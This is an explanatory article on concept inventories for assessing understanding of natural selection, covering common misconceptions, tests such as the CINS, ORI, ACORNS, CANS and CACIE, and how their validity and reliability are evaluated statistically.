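# Concept inventories for assessing understanding of natural selection

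## Natural selection, common mistakes about it, and what a concept inventory is

A concept inventory is a test of one idea in which the wrong answers are based on known mistakes about it. Teachers and education researchers use these tests to learn how students think about the idea as well as how much they know. The format spread from physics, where a test on Newton's laws called the Force Concept Inventory revealed gaps in students' understanding that ordinary course exams had missed. Biologists have since written several inventories on natural selection, the process that Charles Darwin set out in detail in 1859 to explain why living things fit their surroundings so well.

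Natural selection has three components. The members of a population differ from one another (variation). Offspring tend to resemble their parents in some of those differences (inheritance). Some of the heritable differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves (differential reproduction). When all three hold, the variants associated with more offspring become more common from one generation to the next. *Measuring undergraduate evolution learning using the CANS* (Zuckerman and Sbeglia, 2024) lists the same three concepts but calls the third "differential survival and reproduction". *Understanding Natural Selection* (Gregory, 2009), a review of the process and of how people misunderstand it, explains that survival matters only through its effect on offspring. A trait that shortens life can still become more common if its bearers leave more offspring.

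Such differences can be large, because most young die before they breed. An oyster may release 114 million eggs in one spawning, but in a stable population an average of two grow up to reproduce.

New variants come from mutations, which are copying errors in DNA, and from the reshuffling of existing variants in sexual reproduction. Biologists call mutation random only in the sense that the chance of a mutation occurring does not depend on whether it would help the organism. Which variants spread is far from random, because those that help their bearers reproduce tend to accumulate. It is therefore also a mistake to think that adaptation happens by chance.

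### A population that changes while its members do not

*Development and Evaluation of the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection* (Anderson, Fisher and Norman, 2002) describes interviews with biology students that used a drawing of three rows of circles, each row standing for a generation of butterflies. One butterfly in the top row was dark and the rest were light. The interviewer asked what could have made that butterfly, or its ancestors, dark. The student then coloured in the circles to show what would happen over a long time if being dark improved the chances of survival.

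A numerical example makes the expected answer exact. Suppose a meadow supports 120 butterflies, each of which lives for one season and keeps its colour for life. At the start, 24 are dark and 96 are light. Birds spot the light ones more easily, so half of the dark butterflies survive to breed but only a quarter of the light ones do. All survivors breed equally well, and their young bring the population back to 120. To keep the arithmetic simple, each butterfly has one parent and inherits that parent's colour.

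| Generation | Dark at hatching | Light at hatching | Dark that breed | Light that breed | Dark share at hatching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 96 | 12 | 24 | 20% |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 33% |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 67% |
| 5 | 96 | 24 | 48 | 6 | 80% |

If *p* is the dark share at hatching, then *p*/2 of the population survives to breed as dark butterflies and (1 − *p*)/4 as light ones, so the dark share in the next generation is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). A dark share of 20% grows to 80% in four generations, although no butterfly changes colour. This illustrates Gregory's point that "Organisms do not evolve; populations evolve."

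The share of dark butterflies would not rise if any one component were missing. If all 120 butterflies were light, there would be no colour difference for selection to act on. If dark wings came from a cold spell during growth and not from the parent, dark butterflies would still survive better every season, but each new generation would start at 20% dark again. If birds caught both colours equally often, the share would stay near 20%, apart from chance changes. Even if dark butterflies were only 1% more likely to survive than light ones, their share would still rise from 20% to 80%, but it would take about 280 generations instead of four.

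### Four common misconceptions

Education researchers use "misconception" to mean a recurring idea that conflicts with the scientific account. Anderson and colleagues prefer "alternative conception" and add that a sizeable proportion of students usually hold such an idea and that it is hard to change through teaching. The four misconceptions below often occur together in one person's explanation.

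The most familiar mistake is to think that traits change because of need, for example that the butterflies turned dark because they had to hide. This gets the origin of variation wrong. The dark variant was already in the meadow, and danger to the light butterflies could not have produced it. *Major concepts relating to adaptive evolution by natural selection*, a table in Gregory's article, compares the correct view, that new traits arise undirected and may be harmful, neutral or beneficial, with the intuitive view that they arise in response to need and always help. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and so raise the proportion of bacteria that were already resistant, but many students believe that the drug makes bacteria resistant. *Diagnostic of students' misconceptions using the Biological Concepts Instrument (BCI)* (Champagne Queloz, Klymkowsky and colleagues, 2017) reports a test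 of 475 Swiss students in their last year of academic secondary school. When asked how natural selection produces evolutionary change, about 40% chose "producing genes needed for new environments".

Explanations based on need are a type of teleological explanation, which accounts for why something exists by what it is for. Children readily give such explanations, even for rocks, and some say that rocks are pointy so that animals will not sit on them. Adults give them too ("finches diversified in order to survive"), and researchers disagree about when such wording should count as an error.

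One mistake about inheritance is the belief that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. If soot blackens the wings of a light butterfly and birds then overlook it, the butterfly may well leave more young, but they will still be light. The cells that give rise to eggs and sperm are distinct from the rest of the body's cells, and only changes in those reproductive cells can reach the offspring. Scholars took the inheritance of acquired traits for granted for more than 2,000 years, and the belief was still common in Darwin's time.

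Darwin partly accepted the related idea of use and disuse, which holds that organs grow with use and shrink without it, and that offspring inherit the change. He attributed the missing eyes of cave animals "wholly to disuse". The idea depends on the same error about inheritance. It also gives differential reproduction no role, because the organ would shrink even if every animal left the same number of young. When Champagne Queloz and colleagues asked why a structure such as a working eye can disappear during evolution, roughly 34% of the Swiss students answered that it is no longer actively used. About 40% chose the answer scored as best, that the benefits of the structure do not justify the cost of maintaining it. Even that answer does not state how reproduction is involved.

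The hardest misconception to notice is that every member of a population changes gradually, so that all 120 butterflies become a little darker each year. This is another error about variation, because it ignores the existing differences among individuals, without which differential reproduction cannot change a population's traits. The average butterfly becomes darker under both the mistaken account and the correct one, so a test question that asked only whether the population would darken could not distinguish them. In work that Gregory cites, the psychologist Andrew Shtulman found that people who picture whole populations transforming appeal to need three times as often as people who think in terms of changing proportions.

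These ideas are very common. According to Gregory, surveys often find that fewer than 10% of respondents have a working understanding of natural selection, and direct teaching tends to improve understanding only modestly. Rejection of evolution explains little of this misunderstanding, since more people accept evolution than understand how it works, and among students acceptance and understanding are at most weakly related.

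### How a concept inventory differs from an ordinary exam

An ordinary exam mainly measures how much of a course a student has mastered, often for a grade. Champagne Queloz and colleagues argue that most such exams test whether students remember facts, so a student can do well and still hold a misconception. They quote the physicist David Hestenes, who developed the Force Concept Inventory and described it as "a probe of belief systems" and not a test of intelligence.

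Exams and concept inventories have different purposes, so authors write their wrong answers differently. A multiple-choice question consists of a stem (the problem), a key (the right answer) and distractors (the wrong answers). In an exam, a distractor only needs to be wrong and not too silly. In a concept inventory, each distractor should express a misconception, preferably in words close to those that students use. *Samples questions for the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection-Abbreviated* includes an example from a shortened version of the test by Anderson and colleagues. The stem asks for the best description of how a finch population evolves over time. The key is that the proportions of finches with different traits change. One distractor is that the traits of each individual finch change. Another is that mutations occur to meet the finches' changing needs, and the last is that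 the environment causes specific mutations that help individual finches survive and reproduce.

A teacher who learns only that 60% of a class missed this question doesn't know why they missed it. If most of those students chose the distractor about individual finches, the teacher should work on variation within populations. If most chose the one about needs, the teacher should cover where mutations come from. In *Concept inventories as a resource for teaching evolution*, Furrow and Hsu (2019) describe a course with several sections whose instructors use inventory questions this way before teaching starts. Each instructor spends more time on misconceptions that are more common in their section than in the others.

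A concept inventory depends on distractors that attract students who hold the misconceptions being tested. Otherwise, students can find the correct answer by elimination. Someone who guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, but someone who can rule out two as implausible is right half the time, without understanding natural selection any better. *Introduction to concept inventories for medical physics education* (Cetnar, Besemer and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends a slow way of writing questions. Developers settle the core ideas with experts, give students open-ended questions, and interview them without prompting. They turn the mistakes they hear into distractors, then interview students again to check how they interpret the finished questions. Some developers save time by relying on experts' experience of what students get wrong, but they risk writing distractors that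 no student finds tempting.

Cetnar and colleagues define concept inventories as multiple-choice tests, and most of them are. The name also covers some open-response tests, in which students write their own explanations and a scorer uses a rubric to look for scientific ideas and misconceptions.

Researchers also disagree about what a wrong answer reveals. The more common view is that a student who explains evolution by need has a fairly stable model of nature, formed in childhood, which teaching must replace. Others think that many students have no settled model and assemble an explanation on the spot from everyday intuitions. Gregory mentions some support for this, noting that beginners' explanations can be tentative and inconsistent, and may vary with the organism. If students have stable models, a few good questions should be enough to detect them. But if they improvise, an answer is evidence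 of how a student handled one question, so a test needs a range of examples to support a general conclusion.

### Validity as an argument from evidence

Furrow and Hsu adopt the American testing profession's definition of validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. No test is valid in itself, because the same scores can support one use and not another. Scores that show a class understands inheritance better in May than in January, for example, might be poor grounds for failing one of its students. Cetnar and colleagues strongly advise against using concept inventories for grades at all.

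Validation therefore involves gathering evidence for the intended interpretation of a score and against rival explanations. A student may miss the finch question because of a misconception, but also because the text was too long or because a word such as "fitness" suggested physical strength. Zuckerman and Sbeglia distinguish five sources of validity evidence that can help test these explanations.

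Evidence from content concerns whether the questions cover the idea and nothing else. Developers usually get it by asking biologists to review the questions. It is the easiest kind of evidence to find, and 14 of the 16 evolution inventories that Furrow and Hsu identified had some. But biologists cannot say how a beginner will read a question, so researchers also study response processes, the thinking by which students arrive at their answers. They typically ask students to think aloud while taking the test, and check whether those who choose the distractor about need are reasoning from need and whether those who choose the key do so for the right reason.

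Evidence from internal structure comes from statistics on how students' answers to different questions are related. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such tendency. If two questions both test inheritance, students who get one right should be more likely to get the other right, so the correlation should be positive.

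Researchers also use correlation to compare an inventory with other measures. Scores on an inventory should correlate with results from interviews or another test of natural selection, and less strongly with scores on a test of something else, such as reading. A high correlation with reading scores would suggest that the inventory partly measured reading ability.

Finally, generalization concerns whether an interpretation that holds for one group of people also holds for another. An inventory that works with first-year undergraduates at one university may confuse secondary school pupils or fail to challenge biology majors. Developers often leave testing with new groups to others, and it can take years. The Conceptual Assessment of Natural Selection (CANS), a multiple-choice test, appeared in 2016, and Zuckerman and Sbeglia found that nobody had since examined its statistical properties in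 a new population. Their study did so with more than 6,000 undergraduates.

Lists of the five sources differ on the fifth, where Furrow and Hsu put the consequences of testing instead of generalization. For example, if a college used an inventory to sort students into course levels, it would need evidence that the students learned more as a result. Furrow and Hsu also separate validity from reliability, which is the consistency of results when people take a test more than once. A student who always reads "fitness" as strength will give the same wrong answer every time. The results will be consistent, but the teacher will mistake the student's confusion about a word for a misunderstanding of biology.

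## How the main tests were built and what they ask

In 1990, Beth Bishop and Charles Anderson published the first widely used test of students' understanding of natural selection. It had six questions, some multiple-choice and some answered in writing, and was meant for undergraduates who were not majoring in biology. One question was about mosquito populations that the insecticide DDT no longer kills. Another was about seals, which can hunt under water for nearly 45 minutes without breathing. Students had to explain how this ability evolved, assuming that the seals' ancestors could stay under for only a few minutes.

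Bishop and Anderson reviewed textbooks to decide what the test should cover and interviewed students to learn how they reasoned. Two people then coded a random selection of answers, and Bishop and Anderson revised the coding rules where the two disagreed. They published no figure for the level of agreement, so later users could not tell how much a score depended on who gave it. Someone also had to read every answer, which is slow in a class of several hundred.

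### The CINS and Mayr's argument

Dianne Anderson, Kathleen Fisher and Gregory Norman published the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection (CINS) in 2002. It let teachers look for students' mistakes about natural selection with multiple-choice questions that anyone can mark in minutes. They based its content on the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's 1982 restatement of Darwin's argument as five facts and three inferences.

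The first three facts are that any species could multiply without limit if all its young survived and bred, that most populations nevertheless stay roughly the same size, and that the resources they live on are limited. Mayr inferred from them that individuals must struggle for existence and that only some of the young survive. The other two facts are that individuals differ and that they inherit many of their differences. He inferred from these and the struggle for existence that survival depends partly on what an individual has inherited, which is natural selection. His last inference was that over many generations this process changes populations and produces new species.

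| Mayr's step | Concept in the CINS | Key concept in the later ORI |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1: species could multiply without limit | Biotic potential | Reproductive potential |
| Fact 2: populations stay roughly stable | Population stability | None |
| Fact 3: resources are limited | Limited resources | Limited resources |
| Inference 1: only some of the young survive | Limited survival | Competition or limited survival |
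| Fact 4: individuals differ | Variation | Causes of variation |
| Fact 5: much variation is heritable | Heritable variation | Heritability of variation |
| Inference 2: survival depends partly on inheritance | Differential survival | Selective survival |
| Inference 3: populations change and new species arise | Change in populations; origin of species | Change in the distribution of traits |
| Not among Mayr's steps | Origin of variation | See "Causes of variation" |

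Anderson and colleagues treated the origin of species as a separate concept and added the origin of variation, which Mayr took for granted in his argument. That gave them ten concepts, and they wrote two questions on each. Having two questions gives some protection against lucky guesses, because a student has only about a 6% chance of guessing both correctly.

Spreading the questions evenly across the ten concepts can make a score misleading. Four of the concepts (biotic potential, stability, limited resources and limited survival) are about how populations grow and why they stop growing. A student who understood only these would get eight questions right and, by guessing, about three of the other twelve. The total of about 11 out of 20 would look like partial knowledge of natural selection, although the student might know nothing about variation or inheritance.

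Anderson and colleagues grouped the questions under short passages about real research on finches, guppies and lizards. They took the distractors from the published literature on misconceptions and from students' answers to open-ended questions. Biologists then reviewed the questions for accuracy and coverage.

The team also considered two-tier questions, in which a student picks an answer and then a reason for it from a second list. This format can show whether students who answer correctly have a good reason for their answer. But it makes the test longer, and the list of reasons can give away the answer to the first part. With two questions on each of ten concepts, students would have had to make 40 choices instead of 20. The finished CINS uses single questions, many of which have faulty reasons written into the distractors.

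### A new question in the style of the CINS

The following question is invented, but it works in the same way.

> A weed grows in a field, and most of the plants flower on tall stalks. The owner starts mowing the field every two weeks, cutting off everything more than 5 centimetres above the ground. Fifty years later, nearly all the plants flower on stalks shorter than 5 centimetres. What best explains the change?
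>
> A. The plants developed shorter stalks because they needed to keep their flowers below the blades.
>
> B. A few plants had inherited short stalks from the start, and they left more seeds than the tall plants did.
>
> C. The blades shortened the stalks of the tall plants, and those plants passed their shortened stalks on to their seedlings.
>
> D. All the plants changed together, each growing a slightly shorter stalk every year.

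The correct answer is B. A student who chooses A probably thinks that need produces new traits. Option C describes the inheritance of an acquired trait, here a cut stalk. Option D attracts students who picture the whole population changing at once. No option covers use and disuse, because a plant does not exercise its stalk. A second question on the same concept, perhaps about the eyes of a burrowing beetle, could include it.

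Interviews might still reveal a fault in this question. A plant that loses its flowers to the mower produces few seeds, so a careful student could reject C for that reason while still believing that acquired traits can be inherited. The developer would then have to rewrite the option. The multiple-choice format is also a limitation, because option B states that short-stalked plants existed from the start, so a student only has to recognise that idea rather than think of it.

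### The ORI and its composite score

Nehm and Schonfeld (2008), in *Measuring Knowledge of Natural Selection*, counted only two existing tests of the topic, Bishop and Anderson's and the CINS. Both had been written for students not majoring in biology. Ross Nehm, a biology education researcher, developed the Open Response Instrument (ORI) to measure what biology majors learned from a course. Three of its five essay questions come from Bishop and Anderson, and the other two from Nehm's earlier work with Leah Reilly.

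The questions go from familiar to unfamiliar. Students first define natural selection, then explain antibiotic resistance in bacteria, speed in cheetahs and blindness in cave salamanders, and finally suggest how biologists might speed up evolution. The salamander question later caused some dispute. Students have half a page for each answer and about 25 minutes in all.

Scorers use a rubric with seven key concepts, also drawn from Mayr, and a list of known misconceptions. They count each idea wherever it appears, with no upper limit on misconceptions. They also record mistakes not on the list, which a multiple-choice test cannot detect. In one study, Nehm and Schonfeld found students who thought that "survival of the fittest" referred to the fittest species, that "fit" meant genetically dominant, or that evolution required a drastic change of climate. Some believed that salamanders that lost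 their sight gained heritable "super" hearing or smell in return.

When two people scored the same answers, their counts of key concepts had a correlation of 0.78 on one question and 0.77 on another. Their counts of misconceptions in the salamander essays had a correlation of 0.82. The scorers may still have found different ideas, since two people can each count three misconceptions in an essay without identifying the same three.

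The ORI thus counts the different key concepts and the different misconceptions each student uses, and one count can rise without the other falling. *Biology Majors' Knowledge and Misconceptions of Natural Selection* (Nehm and Reilly, 2007) compared two classes after a year of college biology. The class taught with active learning used more key concepts at the end of the course than at the start, but 70% of its students still used at least one misconception, compared with 86% in the traditionally taught class. Counting only key concepts would have overstated both classes' understanding.

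Nehm and Reilly therefore combined the two counts in a single score from 0 to 100, the Natural Selection Performance Quotient. If *K* is the number of different key concepts a student uses across the essays and *M* is the number of different misconceptions, the score has the form

score = 100 × (*K* / (*K* + *M*))^*a* × (*K* / 7)^*b*

The first ratio is the share of the student's ideas that are scientific. The second compares the number of key concepts the student used with the seven in a complete answer. The exponents *a* and *b* stretch the scale so that scores resemble ordinary grades.

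With both exponents set to 1, a student who used four key concepts and no misconceptions would score 57. Nehm and Reilly thought such a student should pass, with a score above 65. The first ratio equals 1 when there are no misconceptions, so *b* is the only exponent that affects this student's score, and it must be smaller than about 0.77 for the student to pass.

The composite score does not always separate students who know a good deal but hold misconceptions from students who know varying amounts and hold none, though Nehm and Schonfeld write that it clearly does. A student with six key concepts and three misconceptions has ratios of 6/9 and 6/7. Their product is 4/7, the same as for a student with four key concepts and no misconceptions. These two students tie whenever the exponents *a* and *b* are equal. If the exponents differ, this tie breaks, but other unlike pairs can still score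 close together. A teacher would want to treat such students differently, since one needs to learn more key concepts while the other has mistaken ideas to give up. The composite is convenient for comparing classes, but for diagnosis a teacher needs the separate counts, which Nehm and Schonfeld also report.

### ACORNS: one question form, many species

Each ORI question sets a different kind of task, so if a student does well on the cheetah question and badly on the salamander question, the reason could be the animal, the difference between gaining and losing a trait, or the wording. *Reasoning about natural selection* (2012), the article that introduced ACORNS to biology teachers, reports that students who reason well about one example often reason badly about another, and recommends that teachers test a wider range of examples.

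ACORNS (Assessing Contextual Reasoning about Natural Selection) keeps the wording of its questions constant and changes the example. The standard question asks how biologists would explain how a living species of some group with a certain trait evolved from an ancestral species without it. For the loss of a trait, "with" and "without" are swapped. A teacher can choose a plant or an animal, familiar or obscure. The number of questions is flexible, and *EvoGrader* (2014), which describes a computer program for scoring the answers, mentions 86.

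Nehm and his colleagues based the test on research into how people become experts. As learners advance, they give more weight to causes and rely less on the situation in which they first met an idea. They gradually come to use scientific ideas more than mistaken ones, but the mistaken ones remain and can still appear in an answer. A test based on this view must be able to record both kinds of idea in the same explanation.

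Multiple-choice questions are poor at capturing mixed ideas. In *The future of natural selection knowledge measurement*, a reply to Anderson and other researchers, Nehm and Schonfeld point out that most students hold a mixture of ideas, but a question that permits only one answer forces an "either-or" choice. A whole test can still show part of the mixture, for instance when a student picks the correct answer to one question and a wrong answer that explains change by need in the next. But a teacher cannot tell from those two answers whether the student combines the ideas or switches between them.

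The ACORNS rubric has nine yes-or-no marks, six for scientific ideas and three for misconceptions. To see how it works, suppose a student has to explain how a wingless moth species on an island evolved from an ancestral species with wings, and gives this invented answer:

> Some of the moths were born with smaller wings because of a mutation. It was very windy, so moths with big wings got blown out to sea. The ones with small wings lived and laid more eggs, and their young had small wings too. Also the moths didn't need to fly any more because there was nothing to fly away from, so they stopped using their wings and the wings shrank until they were gone.

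| Idea | What a scorer looks for | Mark | Words in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Individuals differ, or mutation makes them differ | 1 | "born with smaller wings because of a mutation" |
| Heredity | Parents pass the trait to offspring | 1 | "their young had small wings too" |
| Competition | Individuals compete with one another | 0 | None |
| Limited resources | Food, light or other resources limit survival | 0 | None, though see below |
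| Differential survival | Some variants survive or reproduce more than others | 1 | "lived and laid more eggs" |
| Non-adaptive ideas | Genetic drift or another cause besides selection | 0 | None |
| Need or goal (misconception) | Need, or a goal, directly causes the change | 1 | "didn't need to fly any more" |
| Use and disuse (misconception) | Using a trait, or not using it, changes it over generations | 1 | "stopped using their wings and the wings shrank" |
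| Adaptation as acclimation (misconception) | Organisms adjust to their surroundings and may pass the adjustment on | 0 | None |

The student used three scientific ideas and two misconceptions, so this is a mixed explanation. The same student might well choose the correct answer on a multiple-choice question, because the first half of the explanation describes selection correctly.

The mark for limited resources is debatable. The answer mentions no shortage, so it scores 0 on a plain reading of the category. But in the examples printed in *EvoGrader*, human scorers gave credit for limited resources to a student who wrote that birds had colonised an area without predators, and to another who mentioned "harm from other threats". Scorers who follow those examples could reasonably count "nothing to fly away from", or even the wind, and give a 1. Scorers therefore need training as well as the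 rubric. The mark for need is also debatable, because there is disagreement over when such wording is an error.

The marks record which ideas are present but not how the student connects them. In one printed example, a student writes that cacti developed spines to protect themselves from harm, that spines then became favourable, and that the cacti handed them down. Scorers gave marks for heredity, limited resources and differential survival, and two for misconceptions. They gave none for variation, the one idea that would have explained the spines' origin differently. A teacher who looked only at the total of three scientific ideas would miss that the explanation goes wrong at its first step. Another answer in the same set, about elm seeds, began with a few seeds that differed in shape from the rest, and it earned five marks for scientific ideas and none for misconceptions.

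### The CANS: several species in a multiple-choice test

Research of this kind suggested that the examples in a test matter much more than they had seemed to in 2002. In *Development and Validation of the Conceptual Assessment of Natural Selection (CANS)*, Kalinowski, Leonard and Taper set out to include a wider range of examples in a test that needs no human scorer. The CANS also addresses more misconceptions than the CINS and has more varied types of question. A panel of experts judged the questions relevant to natural selection, and the developers interviewed students to check that their answers reflected their thinking.

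Kalinowski and his co-authors began by drawing a concept map, a diagram of ideas joined by lines. They put mutation, variation, inheritance and selection at the centre and connected them to supporting ideas such as exponential growth, environmental stress and chance events. All the lines led to a fifth category, evolution, which covers how the other four work together. The researchers left out the molecular basis of evolution because they considered it too advanced, and extinction because they considered it a separate subject.

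Of the 24 questions, three are on variation, four on inheritance, four on mutation, five on selection and eight on evolution. The evolution questions, a third of the test, require students to combine ideas, which matters because a student can know each idea but fail to put them together. Eight of the 24 questions are about anteaters, six about bowhead whales, six about saguaro cacti and four about mosquitoes.

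The CANS covers a narrower range of species than it appears to. *Measuring undergraduate evolution learning using the CANS* breaks down the questions and shows that all four on inheritance concern animals, as do the two it classes as being about the loss of a trait. A teacher therefore cannot use the test to find out whether students understand inheritance in plants, or whether they find it harder to explain the loss of a trait in a plant than in an animal. With ACORNS, a teacher can make any such comparison by choosing the examples.

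Each CANS question has between two and four distractors, but its developers did not publish a list of which misconception each one expresses. *Measuring undergraduate evolution learning using the CANS* interprets the distractors as expressing misconceptions about need, use and disuse, nature as an agent that does the selecting, and adaptations arising purely by chance. Teachers who want to know why their students went wrong must interpret the distractors in a similar way, and the usual score, one point for each right answer, does not show which distractors students chose.

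### CACIE: an interview for children who cannot yet read

All these tests require the person taking them to be able to read. Researchers who taught evolution to young children mostly wrote their own interview questions and did not validate them, so their studies were hard to compare. *Introducing CACIE* (Adler, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard interview for kindergarten-age children, the Conceptual Assessment of Children's Ideas about Evolution.

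The researchers used a review of two decades of studies to write 33 questions, with help on the language from a specialist in child development. After three small pilot rounds and interviews with 24 children, they cut the questions to 20. They then used the revised version to interview 85 children: 15 aged five or six and 19 aged seven or eight in the United States, and 51 aged five or six in Germany. Fourteen of the children in Germany took the test twice.

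The 20 questions cover ten concepts, with two questions for each. Three concepts belong to variation, two to inheritance and five to selection, including the origin and extinction of species and common ancestry. The six species to choose from are a snail, a crow, a fox, a fern, a dandelion and an apple tree. Many tests for children use made-up creatures so that nobody has an advantage from knowing the animal. Adler and colleagues chose real species because with an imaginary animal a child must also work out whether the rules of the real world apply.

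The interviewer shows the child a realistic drawing and uses the phrase "What do you think?" in each question, so that the interview seems less like a test. The harder questions are set in a story. Long-beaked and short-beaked crows live on an island and eat different food. A disaster kills the beetles that one kind depends on. The child predicts which crows will die, which will have fewer young, and how many of each kind there will be some years later. Another version has ferns with and without poisonous leaves and an invasion of grasshoppers.

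Interviewers score each answer from 0 to 2. When they ask whether all foxes share a certain trait, a child who says that foxes naturally differ gets 2, one who puts any difference down to age or sex gets 1, and one who denies that foxes differ gets 0. The standard fits the age group, so a child gets full marks for saying that differences arise because the parents differed, whereas an adult would need to mention mutation or the reshuffling of genes. Adler and colleagues accept that setting these standards took some judgement. A high score shows that a child has ideas teachers can build on, but not the understanding that a high CANS score is meant to show.

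| Test | Format | Length | Intended takers | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop and Anderson (1990) | Written and multiple-choice | 6 questions | Undergraduates not majoring in biology | How populations come to have new traits |
| CINS (2002) | Multiple-choice | 20 questions | Undergraduates not majoring in biology | Ten concepts, mostly from Mayr |
| ORI (2007) | Essays | 5 questions | Undergraduates majoring in biology | Seven key concepts and any misconceptions |
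| ACORNS (2012) | Written explanations | Flexible | Undergraduates | Six scientific ideas and three misconceptions, across many species |
| CANS (2016) | Multiple-choice | 24 questions | Undergraduates in introductory biology | Mutation, variation, inheritance, selection and how they combine |
| CACIE (2025) | Interview with pictures | 20 questions | Kindergarten children | Ten concepts, including common ancestry |

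Natural selection is only one part of evolution, and teachers need other tests for most of the rest. Traits can also become more or less common by chance, which is called genetic drift. *Testing validity inferences for Genetic Drift Inventory scores using Rasch modeling* lists Bishop and Anderson's test and ACORNS, but not the CINS, as possibly able to detect ideas about drift, since students may bring it up in their own words. The Genetic Drift Inventory tests it directly. The Measure of Understanding of Macroevolution covers fossils, the formation of species and very long spans of time. Separate questionnaires, such as the Measure of Acceptance of the Theory of Evolution, record whether people accept that evolution happened, which none of the six tests in the table is designed to measure.

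## What statistical analysis of the answers shows

The simplest statistic for a multiple-choice question is its difficulty, the percentage of students who answer it correctly, so a high figure means an easy question. Anderson, Fisher and Norman tried the CINS on 206 undergraduates for their 2002 article, and difficulty ranged from 14.5% on the hardest question to 80.6% on the easiest. Students did worse on the hardest question than the 25% expected from blind guessing, so at least one wrong option must have drawn more students than the right one. Such a question may be working as intended in a concept inventory, provided the students understood it, though an examiner would probably drop it from an ordinary test.

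Discrimination shows whether students with high total scores do better on a question than students with low ones. Nehm and Schonfeld calculated it for 100 biology majors by splitting the class in half by total score and subtracting the lower half's success rate from the upper half's. On question 13, 72% of the upper half and 16% of the lower half answered correctly, which gives a discrimination of 0.56. They considered values above 0.30 acceptable. Questions 4 and 9, which had been marginal in the 2002 trial, passed with the biology majors, but eight other questions fell short. A question's discrimination therefore depends partly on which students take it.

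The table gives their results for the ten CINS concepts, hardest first. In their text, they match some question numbers to the wrong concept (they describe 2 and 14 as questions on population stability), but the answer options show which concept each question tests.

| Concept | Questions | Percentage correct | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in populations | 4 and 13 | 36 and 44 | 0.32 and 0.56 |
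| Origin of variation | 6 and 19 | 29 and 64 | 0.26 and 0.32 |
| Origin of species | 8 and 20 | 49 and 51 | 0.54 and 0.38 |
| Heritable variation | 7 and 17 | 70 and 53 | 0.36 and 0.46 |
| Biotic potential | 1 and 11 | 71 and 59 | 0.14 and 0.26 |
| Population stability | 3 and 12 | 85 and 49 | 0.26 and 0.34 |
| Limited resources | 2 and 14 | 83 and 58 | 0.22 and 0.36 |
| Variation | 9 and 16 | 54 and 89 | 0.52 and 0.18 |
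| Limited survival | 5 and 15 | 77 and 72 | 0.38 and 0.36 |
| Differential survival | 10 and 18 | 81 and 83 | 0.14 and 0.26 |

The top four concepts were also the hardest four for a quite different group of students, the 1,192 in an introductory course for non-majors studied in *Prevalence of Teleological and Lamarckian Misconceptions of Natural Selection Among College Students* (Battisti, 2004).

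The two questions on a concept can give very different results. Questions 6 and 19 both ask where variation comes from, but 29% of the biology majors answered the first correctly and 64% the second. On question 6, 43 of the 100 students chose an option in which organisms change genetically because they need, want or try to, compared with 20 on question 19. A teacher's estimate of how common this misconception is would therefore depend on the question used. The two questions on change in populations gave more consistent results. On question 4, 29 students chose mutations that meet the population's needs and 22 chose the inheritance of learned behaviour. On question 13, the numbers were 25 and 24. However, these similar totals do not prove that the same students chose the same idea both times.

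### How consistent the scores are

Testing a class twice takes time, and students may remember their answers. Researchers therefore usually estimate reliability from a single sitting, by checking how far the questions agree with one another. The usual measure of this internal reliability is Cronbach's alpha. For a test of *k* questions,

alpha = (*k* / (*k* − 1)) × (1 − sum of the question variances / variance of the total scores)

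Variance measures spread. If the answers to different questions are unrelated, the variance of the total scores equals the sum of the question variances, and alpha is 0. If students who get one question right tend to get the others right too, the total scores spread out further and alpha rises towards 1. For Nehm and Schonfeld's biology majors, the question variances add up to 4.10 and the variance of the total scores is about 15.8, so alpha is 0.78.

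In the 2002 trial, the reliability of the CINS was only 0.58 in one class and 0.64 in the other. These figures matter most when judging a single student, because the typical error in a student's score is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the square root of (1 − reliability). At a reliability of 0.58, the typical error is about two thirds of the standard deviation, so much of the difference between two students' scores may be noise. In the sample of biology majors, the standard deviation was 19.9 percentage points and the typical error was 9.3 points, or about two questions. A student with 12 right answers could easily have got 10 or 14 on an equally good set of questions.

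Good questions can still produce low reliability, as measured by alpha. Alpha rises when scores vary widely, as they did among the biology majors, who ranged from 20% to 100% correct. The same questions would give a lower alpha in a class where everyone knows about equally little. Covering ten different ideas also lowers alpha, because students can understand some ideas and not others, which makes their answers less consistent.

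### Whether the ten concepts form ten factors

Factor analysis looks for groups of questions that students tend to get right or wrong together. Researchers working on the CINS used a similar method, principal components analysis, which replaces the 20 questions with a smaller number of combinations called components. A question's loading is its correlation with a component. If students understand the ten concepts separately, the two questions on each concept should load strongly on a component of their own.

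Nehm and Schonfeld interpreted the components in the 2002 results from non-majors as distinct concepts. But in their own data from biology majors, half of the questions loaded most strongly on the first of eight components. Only four of the ten pairs had both questions load most strongly on the same component. Two of those pairs, on limited survival and on change in populations, shared the first component with six other questions. Biotic potential and differential survival were the only concepts with a component of their own. Nehm and Schonfeld concluded that one main factor covered a set of related concepts.

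Analysts usually rotate components, dividing up the same shared variation again so that each question belongs mainly to one component. The article describes rotated components and credits the first with 12.3% of the variation, but the loadings in its table imply 20.6%, which suggests that they come from before the rotation. Before rotation, the first component takes up as much of the variation as it can, so most questions will load on it whenever their answers are positively correlated. This may partly explain why the analysis found one main factor.

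Later evidence gives little support for the ten-part structure. Four biology teachers gave the CINS to 339 students at a mostly Latino, economically disadvantaged high school, and the components again did not match those found in 2002. Samples of this size are small for a 20-question test, and two questions per concept are very few for each concept to appear as a separate factor. Until a larger study finds a stable structure, teachers have little reason to treat the CINS as ten separate measurements. A single main factor would support using the total score, although the total is less useful for deciding what to teach next.

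### The Rasch model and the three-parameter model

The percentage who answer a question correctly depends on the class. The same question looks easy with strong students and hard with weak ones. Item response theory tries to separate the two by placing students and questions on one scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance *P* of a right answer is

*P* = exp(*a* − *d*) / (1 + exp(*a* − *d*))

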